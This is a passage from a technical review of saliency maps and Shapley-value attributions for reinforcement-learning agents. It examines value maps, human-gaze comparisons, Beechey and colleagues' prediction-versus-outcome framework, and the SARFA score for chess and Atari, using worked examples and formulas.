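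The 87% figure reflects a few papers more than the whole field. Two of the 11 papers made over half the claims, and Greydanus and colleagues made eight of the 11 perturbation claims. They tested none of those eight with a further experiment, including the claim that the Space Invaders critic highlights a target in anticipation of a reward.

Only about half a dozen of the survey's 46 claims explicitly mention a critic or a value function, and none of these had experimental support. One, by Mott and colleagues, compares maps for a Pac-Man agent with built-in attention. The policy map was bright along the path the agent was about to take, and the value map was bright along paths it might take much later. This reading is plausible because it fits the definitions of policy and value, but that also makes it easy to accept without a test.

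Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool rather than an explanatory one. Their survey shows only that researchers had rarely checked their explanations, which may still be right. The evidence against particular explanations comes from the paper's experiments.

### Comparison with human gaze

Researchers can also assess a map by comparing it with where skilled people look. Guo, Zhang and colleagues did this for six Atari games in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), using agents trained with PPO, another actor-critic algorithm. They applied the blur method to the actor's output, so their results concern policy maps.

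The researchers needed predicted gaze as well as recorded gaze because their agents reached positions that the human players hadn't. They trained a network on eye-tracking data from expert players, who had played slowly enough to have time to look around. They measured the correlation between the network's predictions and the agents' maps on 100 frames per game. A correlation of 1 means that the two maps have the same pattern, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

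The average correlation was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after. The gaze network's correlation with real human gaze was only 0.562, so 0.320 is less poor than it sounds. But the untrained networks already reached more than half of the trained networks' correlation. One likely reason is that any network's blur map tends to favour objects over plain background, and people look at objects too.

Similarity to human gaze rose with the game score during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. Guo and colleagues argue that similarity reliably predicts changes in performance, but any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Across different algorithms, agents with higher scores also tended to have more human-like maps, with a correlation of 0.631 over five games. This comparison is more informative because it doesn't depend on training time.

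The discount factor also affected the maps. In Breakout, maps for agents trained with $\gamma = 0.9$ were bright mainly on the ball. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the brightness moved to the number of lives left, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ it covered both. The discount factor is part of the definition of $V(s)$, so a critic's map should change with it too, but Guo and colleagues didn't draw critic maps.

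Guo and colleagues also looked at frames from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps were less human-like in these frames than in normal play, and the researchers concluded that the agent fails to detect important objects. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more human-like, which suggested that the agent detects the right objects but chooses poor actions. A simpler possible explanation for the second result is that the enemy is next to the player just before a collision, and it is useful for both people and networks to respond to that spot.

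Agreement with human gaze can't show that a value map is faithful to the critic. Players rarely need to look at the score display, but if a critic relies on it, a faithful map will be bright there and match human gaze poorly.

### Recent value maps

The tunnel reading of Breakout still appears in the worked example from xaitk-saliency. The example reports that holes in the wall strongly affect the value estimate, and suggests that the agent has learned to make holes to get the ball behind the bricks. Like the original reading, this infers the agent's intentions from the critic's output. It isn't independent support for the original, because the example uses the same trained agent that Greydanus and colleagues released.

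The example also contains an error that shows how hard it is to spot a wrong map by eye. Its video pairs each frame with the correct map, but for the still image at the end, the published code lays the map for frame 688 over frame 1070 because it subtracts 1020 from the frame number instead of 638.

Some researchers use value maps alongside other evidence. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (George, 2021) uses blur saliency to check what the built-in attention of several Atari agents seemed to show, and includes separate actor and critic maps for Enduro.

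Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) measured saliency maps instead of judging them by eye. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, they studied how image resolution affects agents in Procgen and drew gradient maps for Starpilot, a game in which the player must track small, fast projectiles. They scaled each frame's gradients to run from 0 to 1 and counted the pixels above 0.1. On the policy maps of their better-performing network design, the share of pixels above this threshold fell from about 28% at 64 by 64 pixels to about 18% at 112 by 112. On the value maps, the share hardly changed with resolution, and the bright areas covered much of the scene.

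Trumpp and colleagues find the broad value maps unsurprising because the value estimate is an assessment of the whole situation. They may be right, but they didn't test this explanation, and a broad gradient map could also reflect weak sensitivity to many irrelevant pixels.

Trumpp and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the Breakout critic's narrow focus on a few bricks, but the two studies differ in game, network and method. The difference in how they display small effects could alone account for much of the discrepancy. A pixel with a tenth of the maximum gradient is at Trumpp and colleagues' threshold, above which every pixel counts fully, whereas a region with a tenth of the maximum effect is practically invisible on a squared map.

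Saliency maps can also be used in training, without a person reading them. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient of a Q-value with respect to each pixel, keep the pixels with the largest gradients and mask the rest. The image encoder then learns to predict the effects of actions from both masked and full images. Sun and colleagues report better performance on 16 simulated control tasks. This is evidence that the training method works, but the masks could help for reasons unrelated to their accuracy. Comparing them with random masks of the same size would help show whether their accuracy matters.

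## What a change in the value estimate can and cannot mean

Some limits on what a value map can mean follow from its scoring formula alone, so they hold for every game and network.

### One direction out of many

As mentioned earlier, Greydanus and colleagues treat the change in output after a blur as an estimate of the gradient along one direction (a finite difference). They make the argument for the actor's logits, but it works equally well for the value estimate. Let $I$ be the original frame, $I'$ the blurred one, and $u$ the direction from $I'$ to $I$, scaled to length 1. For a small step,

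$$V(I) - V(I') \approx \|I - I'\| \times \big(\nabla V(I) \cdot u\big)$$

Here $\|I - I'\|$ is the length of the step, which is greater when more pixels change or each changes more. The term in brackets is the slope of the value estimate in the direction of the step. Blur saliency is half the square of the whole product.

Greydanus and colleagues describe their score as proportional to the squared slope, but the constant of proportionality varies across the frame because a blur changes some regions more than others. Suppose the slope is 0.3 at both a white ball and a dim one, and blurring is a step of length 2 for the white ball and 0.5 for the dim one. Blurring the white ball then changes the estimate by 0.6, for a score of 0.18, while blurring the dim ball changes it by 0.15, for a score of about 0.011. The white ball scores 16 times as high although the critic is equally sensitive to both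 per unit of change. The map is therefore a poor measure of sensitivity, though it is suitable for finding out what happens when the ball fades from view.

A blur is also a large step, so the approximation can be rough. The exact change in the value estimate is the length of the step times the average slope along the straight line from the original frame to the blurred one. If the estimate rises by 0.5 over the first half of that line and falls by 0.5 over the second half, the score is zero.

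The bigger limitation is that a blur map samples only 256 directions of change, while an 80-by-80 frame has 6,400 independent ones. Blurring makes a ball fainter and wider, but it doesn't move the ball or change its colour. If a Pong critic's output depends only on the position of the ball's centre, a blur centred on the ball scores zero, because it spreads the brightness evenly and leaves the centre in place. Moving the ball five pixels could still change the estimate a great deal. A dark region therefore shows only that the critic was insensitive to one particular blur, and the critic may still depend heavily on what is there.

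### Features that work together

Changing one region at a time causes a separate problem, which the earlier example of two enemies in the corridor illustrated. Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equal 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. One critic outputs $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which is 1 if either feature is visible, and another outputs $x_1 x_2$, which is 1 only if both are.

| | $\max(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
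|---|---|---|
| Value with both visible | 1 | 1 |
| Value with only one visible | 1 | 0 |
| Value with neither visible | 0 | 0 |
| Score from hiding one feature | 0 each | 1 each |
| Score from adding one feature to an empty frame | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | ½ each | ½ each |

When the value is the maximum of the two features, hiding either one changes nothing, so both score 0 even though together they account for the entire value. When the value is their product, hiding either one reduces it from 1 to 0, so the scores add up to 2 even though the value is only 1. Adding one feature to an empty frame instead gives each feature a score of 1 for the maximum and 0 for the product. *Explaining by Removing* points out that each of these procedures measures a single marginal contribution per feature and ignores interactions.

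Shapley values average over all the possible marginal contributions. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among players who cooperate. Applied to a critic, the procedure starts with everything hidden, reveals the features one by one, and credits each feature with the change in the estimate when it appears. It then averages the credit over every possible order. With the maximum, whichever feature comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0. With the product, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. The average is one half each in both cases. In general, for a set $F$ of $n$ features,

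$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big)$$

where $v(C)$ is the value estimate when only the features in $C$ are visible.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The credits add up to the difference between the value with everything visible and the value with nothing visible.
- Features that always make the same contribution get the same credit.
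- A feature that never changes the value gets zero.
- The credits for a weighted sum of two games are the weighted sum of the credits for each.

But the rule also discards information about whether two objects are redundant or complementary. The two critics in the table work in opposite ways yet get identical Shapley values, so telling them apart requires looking at the value for each combination of objects.

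*Explaining by Removing* shows that LIME's linear fit can reproduce several of these scores without a penalty that limits the number of features. A fit that gives weight only to the full image and the images with one patch hidden produces the same scores as occlusion, and another choice of weights produces Shapley values. The methods therefore differ partly in how much weight they give each masked image.

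Exact Shapley values need the network's output for all $2^n$ subsets. A frame with ten detected objects takes 1,024 runs, about four times as many as a blur map, and the 256 positions of a blur map would take about $10^{77}$. Sampling random orders makes the problem manageable, but a single order of 256 regions takes 257 runs, as many as the whole blur map, and a stable average needs many orders. The reinforcement-learning papers that Saulières surveys mostly use approximations from the software package SHAP, which evaluate only some of the subsets.

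### Predicting reward and earning it

Fair division of the value estimate still leaves open what the credits explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that they explain the value function as a predictor and don't explain how well the agent performs. To hide features, they average the value over all the states that match what is still visible, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

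$$v(C) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\, V(s')$$

Each $V(s')$ in this sum is the return of the original policy, which receives every feature as input. The calculation removes features from the predictor's input but not from the policy's.

Their simplest example is a grid with two columns and two rows and the goal above the top row. Each move costs 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. The agent starts in one of the two bottom squares, and its best move is always North. Going North is worth 8 from the bottom squares (1 and 2) and 9 from the top ones (3 and 4). The features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. In square 1, the results are:

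| Visible features | Predicted return | Return the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.5 | 8 |
| $x$ only | 8.5 | 8 |
| $y$ only | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |

Revealing $y$ lowers the prediction by 0.5 whether or not $x$ is visible, so the Shapley value of $y$ is −0.5. But the agent would go North and earn 8 in any case, so $y$ contributes nothing to its performance. Beechey and colleagues used exact optimal Q-values for this example, so the discrepancy can't be due to a badly trained critic.

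The opposite discrepancy occurs in Tic-Tac-Toe. An agent that plays optimally against a perfect opponent always draws, so its value is 0 in every state and every square gets a Shapley value of 0. But in the position Beechey and colleagues show, the agent loses unless it notices two of the opponent's marks and blocks the line.

They therefore propose calculating performance instead by hiding features from the agent itself, letting it choose actions based on what it can still see, and measuring the return. The agent's action probabilities are then the average of its probabilities over the states that match the visible features.

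### How long the feature stays hidden

When the agent itself has to act without a feature, the result depends on how long the feature stays hidden. In a second grid, the agent has to go East from state 1 to state 2, then North through states 3 and 4 to the goal. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, calculate the returns when the features are hidden every time the agent is in state 1. The predictions below follow from the averaging formula.

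| Visible in state 1 | Predicted return | Return the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 7.71 | 0 |
| $x$ only | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ only | 6.67 | 4 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value of $x$ | −1.19 | +4 |
| Shapley value of $y$ | −0.52 | +2 |

When neither coordinate is visible, the prediction rises because most of the states the agent visits are closer to the goal than state 1. But the return falls sharply, because the agent now picks North six times out of seven, runs into a wall and stays where it is, losing 1 point each time. It takes seven attempts on average to leave state 1, which cancels out the 7 points the agent goes on to earn. Both coordinates help the agent considerably, even though each lowers the prediction.

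If the coordinates were hidden for only one move, the agent would waste at most one point, and its average return would be about 5.1 instead of 0. For a feature that is instead hidden in every state, Beechey and colleagues (2023) report average contributions of 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$ across the states the agent visits.

To compute a value map, a researcher hides a region of the input for a single evaluation of the critic. The critic learned from the returns of an agent that saw sharp frames, so if blurring the rival car in Enduro lowers the value estimate by 2, an agent that always saw the car blurred would not necessarily score two points less. To measure the effect on the score, the researcher has to blur the car throughout play and count the points.

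### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey and colleagues (2025) separate three things a researcher might want to explain. Behaviour is the probability of an action, and outcome is the return the agent actually gets. Prediction is an estimate of that return, and it is what a value map concerns.

Their example is a car that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, although the route to the left is just as short. At the second, it points left and says 2 miles, and a right turn would take the car off the map. As in the grids, each move costs 1 point and arriving earns 10. The direction and the distance turn out to have equal Shapley values, so each number here applies to both:

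| | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign affects which way the car turns, but either turn leads to the same return. The sign lowers the predicted return because it shows that the car is still far away.

The paper's uniqueness theorems apply Shapley's 1953 result to each target in turn. Given a rule for what happens when features are hidden, only one division of credit meets the four conditions. That division depends heavily on the rule. For instance, if the car turns at random whenever direction is hidden, direction gets all the credit for the first turn (+0.5) and distance gets none.

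To support their own rule, Beechey and colleagues prove that averaging over matching states approximates the full prediction with the lowest mean squared error possible using only the remaining features. They prove the same for the policy.

Averaging Shapley values for the prediction can't rank features across a whole game, because every feature's average contribution over the states the agent visits is exactly zero. Each Shapley value measures a departure from the average prediction, and the departures cancel. In the first grid, for example, $y$ adds 0.5 in half of the states and subtracts 0.5 in the other half. Averaging absolute or squared values would avoid the cancellation. Contributions to the outcome don't generally cancel in this way.

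### When the prediction is the right thing to explain

Beechey and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Shapley values for a value function have no relation to an agent's performance or behaviour. The 2025 paper treats prediction as worth explaining in its own right, which seems fairer. An engineer who wants to know why a critic overestimates some frames needs an explanation of the critic's output, and the critic's errors also affect the actor's training. As explanations of a prediction, the zeros in Tic-Tac-Toe are correct, because no square helps to predict a return that never varies.

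Prediction and behaviour sometimes correspond closely. In a dice game from the 2025 paper, the agent can re-roll either of two dice and wins if they total at least 10 when the game ends. With a 3 and a 6, the 3 contributes −0.22 to the predicted return and the 6 contributes +0.23. In every state of this game, a die has a negative contribution exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the same clue can help the agent and lower its value estimate. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is right. This leaves two possible codes. The clue helps the agent choose its next guess and improves its return by narrowing the options, but it lowers the value estimate because a clue of zero would have left only one code. A viewer who saw the clue highlighted on a value map could easily read it as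 either effect, especially if the score is squared and so has no sign.

Someone auditing a critic also has to decide how to fill in the hidden features. Suppose a critic's output equals $x_1$, a feature of the road, and does not depend on $x_2$, the score display. The two features always agree, and each is 1 in half of all frames. When both are 1, averaging the output over states that match the visible features gives 0.5 with nothing visible and 1 as soon as either feature is visible. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.25, so the display gets half the credit even though it has no effect on the output.

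Filling in hidden features independently gives 0.5 to the road and 0 to the display. This answers the auditor's question more directly, but it can create combinations of features that never occur in the game. *Explaining by Removing* favours averaging over matching inputs because only that approach is consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. Beechey and colleagues mostly do the same and point out that networks tend to use every feature at least a little. Both approaches are defensible, but averaging over matching inputs measures the information a feature carries about the prediction, while filling in features independently measures the network's direct use of that feature.

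Neither kind of Shapley value reveals the mechanism inside the network. Beechey and colleagues warn against interpreting these values as causes, and an error in their 2023 paper illustrates the risk. They accidentally swapped the contributions of a taxi's $x$ and $y$ coordinates, then gave a plausible explanation for the swapped values, involving the taxi picking up passengers in the wrong place. They corrected the error in 2025 and noted that their explanation was based on only some of the combinations of features.

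### Approximating the values at scale

Exact calculation under this framework takes time proportional to $2^n$ multiplied by the number of states. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces it with two trained networks. The first receives a state with some features masked and is trained to predict the output for the full state. Many states look the same once masked, so its best prediction is their average output, which is the $v(C)$ that the Shapley formula needs. The second learns to output the Shapley values for any state in a single pass. Explaining outcomes requires an additional network that estimates the returns of agents that act with features hidden.

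In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available for comparison, the mean squared error for outcome explanations and their components fell below 0.01. Errors in the masked predictions carried over into the Shapley values. Beechey and Şimşek also skipped the masked network by replacing each average with one randomly drawn matching state. For behaviour explanations, this roughly halved the total training time and gave more accurate results.

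In an experiment on prediction, they trained a Q-network and the explanation networks side by side so that the explanations could keep up with the changing agent. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error rose sharply when the agent's play improved quickly, but with ten or more it stayed fairly low. An explanation network that was accurate for an earlier version of the agent may therefore be wrong about the current one.

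The largest test had 36 features and at least $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ states. Training for behaviour explanations stabilised after about as many updates as in smaller versions of the game, which is encouraging for the method's compute requirements. But nobody could check the accuracy because the exact values could not be computed. A low error for the network that outputs Shapley values shows only that it agrees with the masked network. Thirty-six features is also far fewer than the number of pixels in an Atari frame, and Beechey and Şimşek describe continuous states as an unsolved problem.

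Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, object that explanations from a separate masked network describe that network rather than the agent. Beechey and Şimşek can reply that a perfectly trained masked network gives the exact averages, but real ones are imperfect. Farhadyar and colleagues instead train the agent's own network to handle missing features, and use it both to act and to explain. They compared the resulting Shapley values for the Q-value of the best action with exact ones, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order:

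| Game | Agent's own network | Separate network |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe, near-perfect opponent | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Minesweeper, 4 × 4 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

The agent's own network does better each time, though the margin against a random opponent is small. A correlation of 0.67 is also modest for a nine-square board, where the researchers could evaluate every subset.

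Two moves can have the same expected return even though one is safe and the other is a gamble, and a map of the expected return does not show this difference. Farhadyar and colleagues attribute both the expected return and its variance to features, and they separate the variance due to hidden features from the variance due to chance in the game itself.

This method doesn't work on agents already trained in the ordinary way, such as the A3C agents used for the best-known value maps. Most other recent work explains policies. For example, *ReShap* (2026) uses Shapley values to distil an agent's policy into a simpler, interpretable one.

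## Separating the reasons for an action from the value of a state

A chess piece can be very valuable to a player without being a reason for the next move. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argue that earlier saliency scores mix up these two kinds of importance. They propose SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a score meant to measure only a feature's influence on one chosen action.

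### The queen and the pawn

In their main example, the chess engine Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to the square b6 (written Bb6), where it attacks Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7 at once. White's knight on a4 protects the bishop, so if the black queen takes it, the knight can take the queen.

Puri and colleagues remove one piece at a time and have the engine score every move again, treating the scores as Q-values. Removing White's queen on d1 lowers the score of every White move by a large and roughly equal amount, although the queen plays no part in the attack. Removing the knight lowers the score of Bb6 in particular. Removing Black's pawn on c6 barely changes the score of Bb6 but raises the score of another move, Bb4.

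In an idealised version of this position, the different scores would give the following results:

| Piece removed | Change in value estimate | Change in Q-value of Bb6 | Change in move probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| White queen, d1 | Large | Large | Small |
| White knight, a4 | Large | Large | Large |
| Black pawn, c6 | None, unless Bb4 becomes the best move | Small | Large |

A value map therefore marks the queen, and so does object saliency, which measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value. A policy map computed from probabilities marks the pawn but not the queen. Puri and colleagues wanted a map that marks only the knight.

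(Greydanus and colleagues computed their policy maps from logits, which makes matters worse. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, but their score counts it as a change.)

The complaint is a fair criticism of object saliency, because Iyer and colleagues presented their maps as explanations of why an agent took an action. It is a less fair criticism of a value map, because White is worse off without a queen and a map of the value estimate should show that.

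### From two requirements to one score

Puri and colleagues set two requirements. Specificity means a feature should score highly only if removing it lowers the chosen action's Q-value much more than the Q-values of the other actions, which rules out the queen. Relevance means a feature should score low if removing it mainly changes the expected rewards of other actions. This is meant to rule out the pawn.

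To measure specificity, SARFA converts the Q-values into relative scores that add up to 1, using the softmax function. For the chosen action $\hat a$ in state $s$,

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

where $s'$ is the state after the perturbation. The drop $\Delta p$ is large when the chosen action loses ground to the others. It is zero when every Q-value falls by the same amount, because softmax depends only on the differences between them.

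The pawn still gets through this test. As Puri, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*, explain, the relative score of Bb6 falls when the pawn disappears, but only because Bb4 has improved. SARFA therefore also leaves out the chosen action and applies softmax to the rest:

$$P_{\text{rem}}(s,a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{b \neq \hat a} e^{Q(s,b)}} \quad \text{for } a \neq \hat a$$

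It then compares these relative scores before and after the perturbation, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}$$

The divergence is zero if the other actions keep their relative standing and has no upper limit. Puri and colleagues turn it into a similarity between 0 and 1, then take the harmonic mean of that similarity and the drop:

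$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The harmonic mean of two positive numbers is less than twice the smaller one, so a feature needs both a large $\Delta p$ and a large $K$ to score highly.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, and takes the first. That action's relative score is $e^2/(e^2 + e + 1)$, or about 0.67. Three objects are on the screen, and hiding each one changes the Q-values differently. In the value column, $V(s)$ is the highest Q-value, on the assumption that the agent always takes the best action.

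| Q-values after hiding | Change in $V$ | $\Delta p$ | $D_{KL}$ | $K$ | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −1) | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1, 0) | −1 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| (2, 1, 2) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The first object is like the queen. Hiding it lowers the estimated value of every action by one point, so SARFA gives it a score of zero. The second object is like the knight and gets the highest score.

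The third object is like the pawn in that hiding it only makes another action better. SARFA still gives it a score of 0.36, about two thirds of the knight's. With no relevance penalty ($K = 1$), it would have scored 0.39. The penalty is mild because a harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two numbers, here $\Delta p$. To halve the score of 0.39, $K$ would have to fall to about 0.16, which requires a divergence of about 5.1, eleven times the one in the example.

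The penalty doesn't apply when hiding an object changes the Q-values of all the other actions equally. If hiding it raises both of the other actions by 1, giving Q-values of (2, 2, 1), the gap between those two actions stays the same. The divergence is then zero and the score is 0.39, the same as if the chosen action had dropped by 1. SARFA therefore can't distinguish an object that raises the chosen action's Q-value from one that lowers those of all the alternatives equally. For an agent with only two actions, the penalty never applies, because a single remaining action always has a relative score of 1.

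It is also debatable whether the saliency map should leave the pawn dark. If removing the pawn would make Bb4 as good as Bb6, the pawn is a good answer to the question "why Bb6 rather than Bb4?" The relevance requirement excludes such answers by definition.

### The scale of the Q-values

Changing the units of reward only rescales a signed occlusion map, and normalising the map undoes the change. The pattern of a SARFA map changes, because the exponentials in softmax magnify large differences far more than small ones. In the worked example, changing the scale has these effects:

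| Q-values multiplied by | Knight-like object | Pawn-like object | Pawn-like object, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The relevance penalty has practically no effect on the small scale, but on the large scale it cuts the pawn-like object's score by more than three quarters, and the knight-like object scores 6.5 times as high as the pawn-like one instead of 1.5 times. A researcher could get either map from the same agent by choosing the units of reward.

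Chess engines commonly express evaluations in pawns or hundredths of a pawn. A one-pawn advantage is 1 in the first unit and 100 in the second, and at 100, softmax gives practically all the weight to the better move. Wang and colleagues' Seaquest agent has a much smaller gap between its two best actions, averaging 0.04. If an agent has just two actions with that gap, an object that accounts for the whole gap gets a SARFA score of only about 0.02.

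The level of the Q-values can also vary widely within one game, as it did for the Pac-Man agent of Huber and colleagues. The level itself does not affect SARFA, but if the gaps between actions grow along with it, the relevance penalty will be far stricter in some frames than in others. Dividing the Q-values by a fixed number before applying softmax would let the researcher control this, but it would add another setting to choose.

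A simpler way to ignore the value of the state is to measure the change in the chosen action's advantage. If the advantage is the action's Q-value minus the plain average of the three actions' Q-values, the objects in the worked example score 0, 1 and 0.67. Multiplying the rewards by 10 multiplies these scores by 10 but doesn't change their ratios. This version has no relevance penalty, but SARFA's penalty often has little effect.

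### Scores below zero and moves that disappear

Puri and colleagues define SARFA as a number between 0 and 1, but the formula can give a negative number when hiding an object makes the chosen action look better. If hiding an object changes the Q-values in the example from (2, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 0), the relative score of the first action rises from 0.67 to 0.84, so $\Delta p$ is −0.18 and the formula gives −0.43.

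Negative values of $\Delta p$ can also make the score unstable. If $\Delta p$ is −0.5 and $K$ is 0.5, the denominator is zero. Near that point, a tiny change in the input can switch the score from a huge positive number to a huge negative one. Implementations of SARFA therefore need a rule for negative values, and the obvious one is to set them to zero. That keeps the score in the stated range but hides every feature that counts against the chosen action, such as an enemy that makes a move risky without changing which move the agent chooses.

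In chess, SARFA compares only moves that are legal both before and after a piece is removed. Removing the bishop that plays Bb6 makes that move illegal, so its new relative score is undefined. But the map for one published example, a queen sacrifice on h7, highlights the queen that makes the move. The moving piece must therefore get its score from some additional rule.

Kings never get a score, because removing one makes the position illegal. In another published example, White gives up a rook because the black rook that recaptures it will be pinned to the black king. The king is essential to that tactic but can't appear on the map. Empty squares can't appear either, although a move often depends on an open line. Puri and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and suggest measuring the importance of empty squares by adding pieces to the board.

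In their appendix, Huber and colleagues define $K$ as the divergence itself instead of $1/(1 + D_{KL})$. Taken literally, this would reverse the relevance requirement, so the knight-like object in the worked example would score 0 and the pawn-like object 0.32. This may only be an error in the write-up, but anyone who reuses their SARFA results should check the formula in the code.

### What SARFA measures in an actor-critic agent

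Puri and colleagues say that all their experiments need only the agent's Q-values. For Atari, however, they used A3C agents trained by Greydanus and colleagues, which have no Q-values. SARFA requires a number for every action, so the logits are the natural substitute.

With logits, $P(s,\hat a)$ is the actual probability that the actor gives to the action. The scale is no longer arbitrary, because training fits the logits to produce probabilities through softmax. But a logit isn't a prediction of reward. An actor may choose an action 99% of the time even though that action is only slightly better than the alternatives, so a SARFA map drawn from logits can differ greatly from one drawn from accurate Q-values for the same frame.

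The Atari maps are therefore policy maps for one action and don't use the critic's output. Puri and colleagues drew them for Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, using the same frames and blur as Greydanus and colleagues. They found that SARFA highlighted fewer regions and left out several that had nothing to do with the action, but they judged relevance by looking at the frames. Pictures alone don't show whether a map highlights fewer regions because it has removed noise or because it has removed something the actor relied on.

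The appendix of *Explain Your Move* shows three SARFA maps of a single chess position, one for each of the engine's top three moves. The map for the queen move Qd4 highlights a pawn on g7, which the queen protects from its new square. The maps for the other two moves don't highlight that pawn. A value map couldn't show this difference between moves, because the position has only one value estimate.

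### One hundred labelled puzzles

To go beyond examples, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players with Elo ratings above 2200 (roughly master level) marked the pieces they considered important for playing that move. A piece counted as important if at least two players marked it. The labels are public as the *Chess Saliency Dataset* (2020).

The maps came from Stockfish 10, a chess engine that searches ahead through possible moves and evaluates the resulting positions with heuristics. Because Stockfish 10 is not a reinforcement-learning agent, the test measured changes in the engine's move scores, not in a critic's value estimate.

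Puri and colleagues compared the methods with ROC curves, which plot the share of important pieces that score above each cut-off against the share of unimportant pieces that do. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece scores higher than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SARFA reached 0.92 and did better than the methods of Greydanus and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues.

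SARFA's area stayed at 0.92 when the researchers removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant, and again when they removed one with a low SARFA score. They take this as evidence of robustness. But the second result is close to guaranteed, because a low SARFA score usually means that the piece has little effect on the choice of move. An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual maps.

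The harmonic mean did better on the puzzles than the other ways of using the two terms that Puri and colleagues tried, namely each term alone, the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the minimum. The worked example shows why some of these fail:

| Object | $\Delta p$ alone | $K$ alone | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen-like | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
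| Knight-like | 0.36 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Pawn-like | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

$K$ alone gives the maximum score to any object that leaves the other actions' relative standing unchanged, even one that affects nothing. The ordinary average has a weaker form of the same problem, and it ranks the queen above the pawn. The remaining four measures rank these three objects in the same order. The case for the harmonic mean over the geometric mean or the minimum therefore rests on the puzzle results rather than on a principle, and 100 positions from one game, scored by one engine, are limited evidence.

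### Agreement with experts

Huber and colleagues point out that the puzzle test measures whether a map matches human reasoning, which is different from whether it is faithful to the agent. Suppose an engine had a bug that gave a large bonus to a white bishop on b6 whenever Black had a pawn on c6. It would play the right move in the example for a bad reason. A faithful map would highlight the pawn, but that would be a mistake according to the experts' labels.

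For Stockfish in these puzzles, the gap is probably small. Each position has a single correct move, usually based on a short tactic, and a strong engine that finds the move has most likely calculated the same captures as the experts. The experts' labels are therefore a reasonable substitute for the engine's reasons. This argument doesn't apply to an Atari agent that plays badly or has learned an accidental cue, and a faithful map is most useful for those agents.

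The test's design also favours SARFA, because the experts marked the pieces that were important for the correct move, which is close to SARFA's definition of what a map should show. If they had marked the pieces that most affected who was winning, the queen on d1 would have been a correct answer, and a score based on the value estimate would probably have done much better. Puri and colleagues also tested the maps on chess players solving puzzles, which is evidence about usefulness but, again, not about fidelity.

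### Why SARFA can't explain a critic

SARFA removes the value of the state completely. Since $Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$, the value appears as the same factor in every term of the softmax and cancels:

$$\frac{e^{V(s) + A(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(s) + A(s,b)}} = \frac{e^{A(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_b e^{A(s,b)}}$$

The same happens in $P_{\text{rem}}$. The score therefore depends only on the advantages before and after the perturbation, and a feature that affects only $V(s)$ scores exactly zero. A researcher also cannot apply SARFA to the critic, because a critic outputs only one number. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so $\Delta p$ would be zero everywhere.

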